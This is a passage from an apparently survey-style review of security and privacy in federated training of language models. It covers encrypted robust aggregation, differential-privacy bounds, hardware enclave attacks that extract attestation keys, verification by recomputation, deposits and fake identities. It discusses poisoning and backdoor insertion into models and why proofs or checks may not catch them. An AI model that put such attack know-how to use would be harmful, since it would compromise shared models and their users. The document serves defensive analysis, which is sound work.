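*ByzSFL* (2025) has each client calculate its own FLTrust weight on unencrypted data and prove in zero knowledge that the weight is correct. The server then only has to add up encrypted numbers. But a client presumably needs to know the server's reference update to calculate its weight, and that knowledge would also help an attacker design an update that gets a high weight.

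*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses two or more servers and a secret multiplier. If three encrypted values are 2, 5 and 3 and the multiplier is 7, the servers decrypt 14, 35 and 21, which they can sort with little computation and without learning the original values. The system can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and clients can verify the result as long as one server is honest. Kasyap and colleagues report that it is up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust between servers.

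A shared multiplier hides the size of the values but not their ratios. Several reconstruction attacks work without a gradient's size, so the privacy of such a scheme depends on what the servers decrypt. Distances between updates reveal much less than the updates' entries do.

The other difficulty is finding servers that won't collude. Ma and colleagues argue that collusion is hard to rule out when one organisation owns all the servers. Their objection is weaker for a group of hospitals, which could ask two of its members to run the servers.

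Some published figures for encryption overhead cover only a tiny part of a model. *SafeLM* (2026), which describes a system for federated language models, reports that encrypting just 35 parameters makes a training round 18.6 times as long for each client.

### Adding up updates in groups

A simpler compromise is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This is bucketing with the individual updates hidden. It needs no new cryptography, but larger groups improve privacy and weaken robustness.

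In the worst case, f attackers contaminate f different groups. A median needs a majority of clean groups, so with n clients in groups of size s,

$$\frac{n}{s} > 2f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < \frac{n}{2f}$$

With 10 attackers among 100 clients, a group can have at most four members. Groups that small protect clients little, because the client attack mostly decoded the combined update of four clients. Groups of 20 would hide each client better, but as few as three attackers could then contaminate three of the five groups.

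### What differential privacy guarantees

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, while differential privacy limits how much the result can reveal about anyone. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D contain the record and D′ not contain it, and let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

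$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose δ is close to zero and the attacker tolerates a false positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 1, the attacker can detect at most 0.27% of members. The limit rises to 2% with ε = 3 and 15% with ε = 5. With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit. Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" gives a slightly better limit of 99.97%.

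These are limits for the best possible attacker, and a real one will usually do worse. A model with ε = 8 may therefore resist every known attack, but not because of the guarantee. Vu and colleagues' trap in the weights, for example, still worked almost perfectly with ε = 10.

### Protecting a record or a whole client

The definition depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has three records in the data, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 3 for the patient, and the limit on detection rises from 0.27% to 2%. For a hospital with 1,000 records, it becomes ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection.

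Client-level protection lets D and D′ differ in everything that one client holds. The server clips each client's whole update to a length C and adds noise to the sum. This works well for a phone keyboard with millions of users, because the noise is small compared with the sum of so many updates, but it works badly for ten hospitals. In the earlier example with FLAME's formula, the noise was about 7,200 times C. Averaging over ten clients reduces it to 720 times C, and reducing it to C would take about 7,200 clients. Each additional round requires more noise to keep the same total guarantee.

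Secure aggregation can reduce how much noise each client has to add. If 100 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The server sees only the sum, so privacy depends on the noise in the sum. Without secure aggregation, each client would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its own update, and the sum would be ten times as noisy.

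Robust rules such as Krum and the median can need more noise than plain averaging, because one client can change their result more. Suppose five clients send −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, so that the median is 1. If one client changes from 1 to −1, the median falls to −1, while the average moves by only 0.4. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that replacing one honest client can move the result of Krum or the median by up to 2C. With n clients, an average can move by at most 2C/n. With 100 clients, Krum and the median would therefore need about 100 times as much noise as plain averaging for the same privacy guarantee.

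### The cost in accuracy

Adding noise makes the model perform worse but barely slows training. In SafeLM's measurements, a training round took only 4% longer with noise.

As described earlier, noise strong enough to stop the attacks made Llama 2 7B produce gibberish in Chen and colleagues' experiment and lowered BERT's accuracy by 40 percentage points in Deng and colleagues' experiment. Both federations were small, with 10 and 30 clients respectively, and one would expect the worst results in small federations.

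Results are more encouraging when a model is trained in one place, but the loss of performance is still large. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that it performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Because the guarantee covers single sequences, a fact that appears in many of them gets less protection.

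Fan and colleagues describe a general bound of the form

$$C_1 \le \ell_p + C_2\,\ell_u$$

where ℓ_p is the privacy leakage, ℓ_u is the loss of usefulness, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. It implies that a federation can't make both losses zero. But the bound is of little practical help in choosing ε, because Fan and colleagues give no values of the constants for any particular model.

### Trusted hardware

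A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. In principle, this makes it possible to inspect updates while keeping them private. Clients check the attestation and send their updates to the protected program, which decrypts them, runs any robust rule and releases only the result. The program runs at close to normal speed, so this is the only approach here that could plausibly handle full updates to a large language model.

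The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device between the processor and its memory:

- **Battering RAM** used a device that cost about $50 to redirect memory accesses, which defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory.
- **WireTap** recorded the encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. Identical data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted, and the researchers used this to extract the key that signs SGX attestations.
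- **TEE.fail** extended this approach to newer DDR5 machines and extracted attestation keys from Intel systems. On AMD systems, it recovered signing keys from encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation keys. The researchers also used the attack to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected GPUs.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these out of scope for their products. That may be acceptable in a guarded datacentre, where an attacker must get past the operator's staff. In a network of volunteers, though, the attacker may own the machine and work on it undisturbed. An owner who extracts the key can run any program and sign a statement that it is the approved one, so the damage isn't limited to that machine.

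### Checking the work by repeating it

A network that trains on public data can check a participant by repeating its computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that duplicating all the work in a pipeline takes half of the network's resources, so their system, SENTINEL, looks for statistical anomalies instead. They also reject random spot checks for pipelines because some attacks can damage the model within a few steps.

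Two honest machines may also get different results from the same computation. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow over many training steps.

Verde, which the company Gensyn published in 2025, fixes the order of operations so that different GPUs produce identical results. At least two providers then do the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. It then finds the first operation that differs within that step and repeats only that operation. The referee needs very little computing power, and the result is correct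 if at least one provider is honest. However, duplicating the training at least doubles the computation required.

Checking generated text takes less computation. TOPLOC, also from 2025, produced the fingerprints that INTELLECT-2's workers submitted. It stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which for an 8-billion-parameter model is about a thousandth of the size of the activations it summarises. Checking is much faster than generating because the validator already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

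Both methods show that a participant ran the right computation on the stated input, but not that the input was harmless. A hospital also can't let others repeat its training without handing over its records. A zero-knowledge proof of the entire training step would avoid sharing the records, but a malicious hospital could still train correctly on poisoned data and produce a valid proof.

### Deposits

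Spot checks are more effective if a participant has something to lose. Suppose a worker saves an amount g by faking a task, the network checks a share q of tasks, and a worker caught cheating forfeits a deposit D. Cheating then loses money on average if

$$D > \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

If the network checks 1% of tasks, a worker's deposit has to be at least 99 times what the worker would save by faking a task. For an hour of work on a GPU that costs $1.25 an hour, the deposit would have to be at least about $124.

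This calculation works only for a participant who cares about the money. Someone who wants to put a backdoor in a widely used model may consider a few hundred dollars a small expense. Deposits also make false alarms more serious, because honest workers who are banned lose money as well as their places. In one of Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests, five of every eight workers that SENTINEL banned were honest.

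### Fake identities

Most guarantees in this field depend on how many participants are honest. The median needs more than half of them to be honest, and Krum needs n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of Byzantine ones. If ten honest clients take part and an attacker registers eleven identities, the attacker has the majority and can set the median to any value.

Fake identities threaten privacy too. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, any t clients can rebuild another client's secrets, so a server that controls t identities can remove both of a client's masks and read its update. Armadillo chooses its committee at random from the clients, so an attacker with enough identities would eventually win enough seats on it. Ma and colleagues' main settings assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt, which nobody can guarantee in a network that anyone can join.

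A federation of hospitals can check who its members are. An open network can charge a deposit for each identity, which makes fakes expensive but not impossible. It can also weight participants by their deposits or by the work they can prove they have done. Splitting one deposit between ten identities then brings no advantage, but a participant with more than half of the deposited money controls a weighted median alone. These measures replace the assumption that most participants are honest with the assumption that honest participants hold most of the money or computing power.

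### The zero-trust proposal

In computer security, "zero trust" means that a network doesn't trust a device merely because the device has logged in. Li and colleagues propose applying this idea to foundation models on connected devices. Their survey sets out four principles:

- Each device gets only the access that it needs.
- The network keeps checking devices after they log in.
- Data stays confidential and protected from tampering.
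- Software watches for unusual behaviour and adjusts access.

The survey lists six components for putting these into practice: authentication, secure aggregation, anomaly detection, blockchains, trusted hardware and encrypted communication. Strong authentication, for example, makes fake identities harder to create, and limited access would reduce the damage a hijacked device can do.

However, the proposal lists components without specifying a working protocol. It recommends both secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, and defences such as FLTrust, which have to inspect them. Li and colleagues cite systems that compare encrypted updates, but they don't select one or estimate its overhead for a foundation model. They include more efficient cryptography and training that resists poisoning among their open problems.

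The survey reports no experiments of its own, and the figures it cites come from other systems, mostly for access control. One re-evaluates a smart-home device's permissions in under 10 milliseconds, and another detects insider threats with a false positive rate below 3.2%. These results suggest that continuous checks can be fast enough, but they don't show whether the checks would catch a poisoned update from an authorised device. The closest evidence measures the inference speed of BERT and LLaMA on trusted hardware, not resistance to attack.

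Some of the survey's descriptions are also unreliable. For example, it says FLAME tests updates on specially designed inputs, but FLAME groups the updates, clips them and adds noise.

Its recommendation of trusted hardware needs the most caution. Li and colleagues themselves describe connected devices as "often physically exposed". The 2025 attacks targeted server processors, so they may not work on the chips in small devices. Still, a design that relies on such chips has to assume that some attackers will have physical access to the device.
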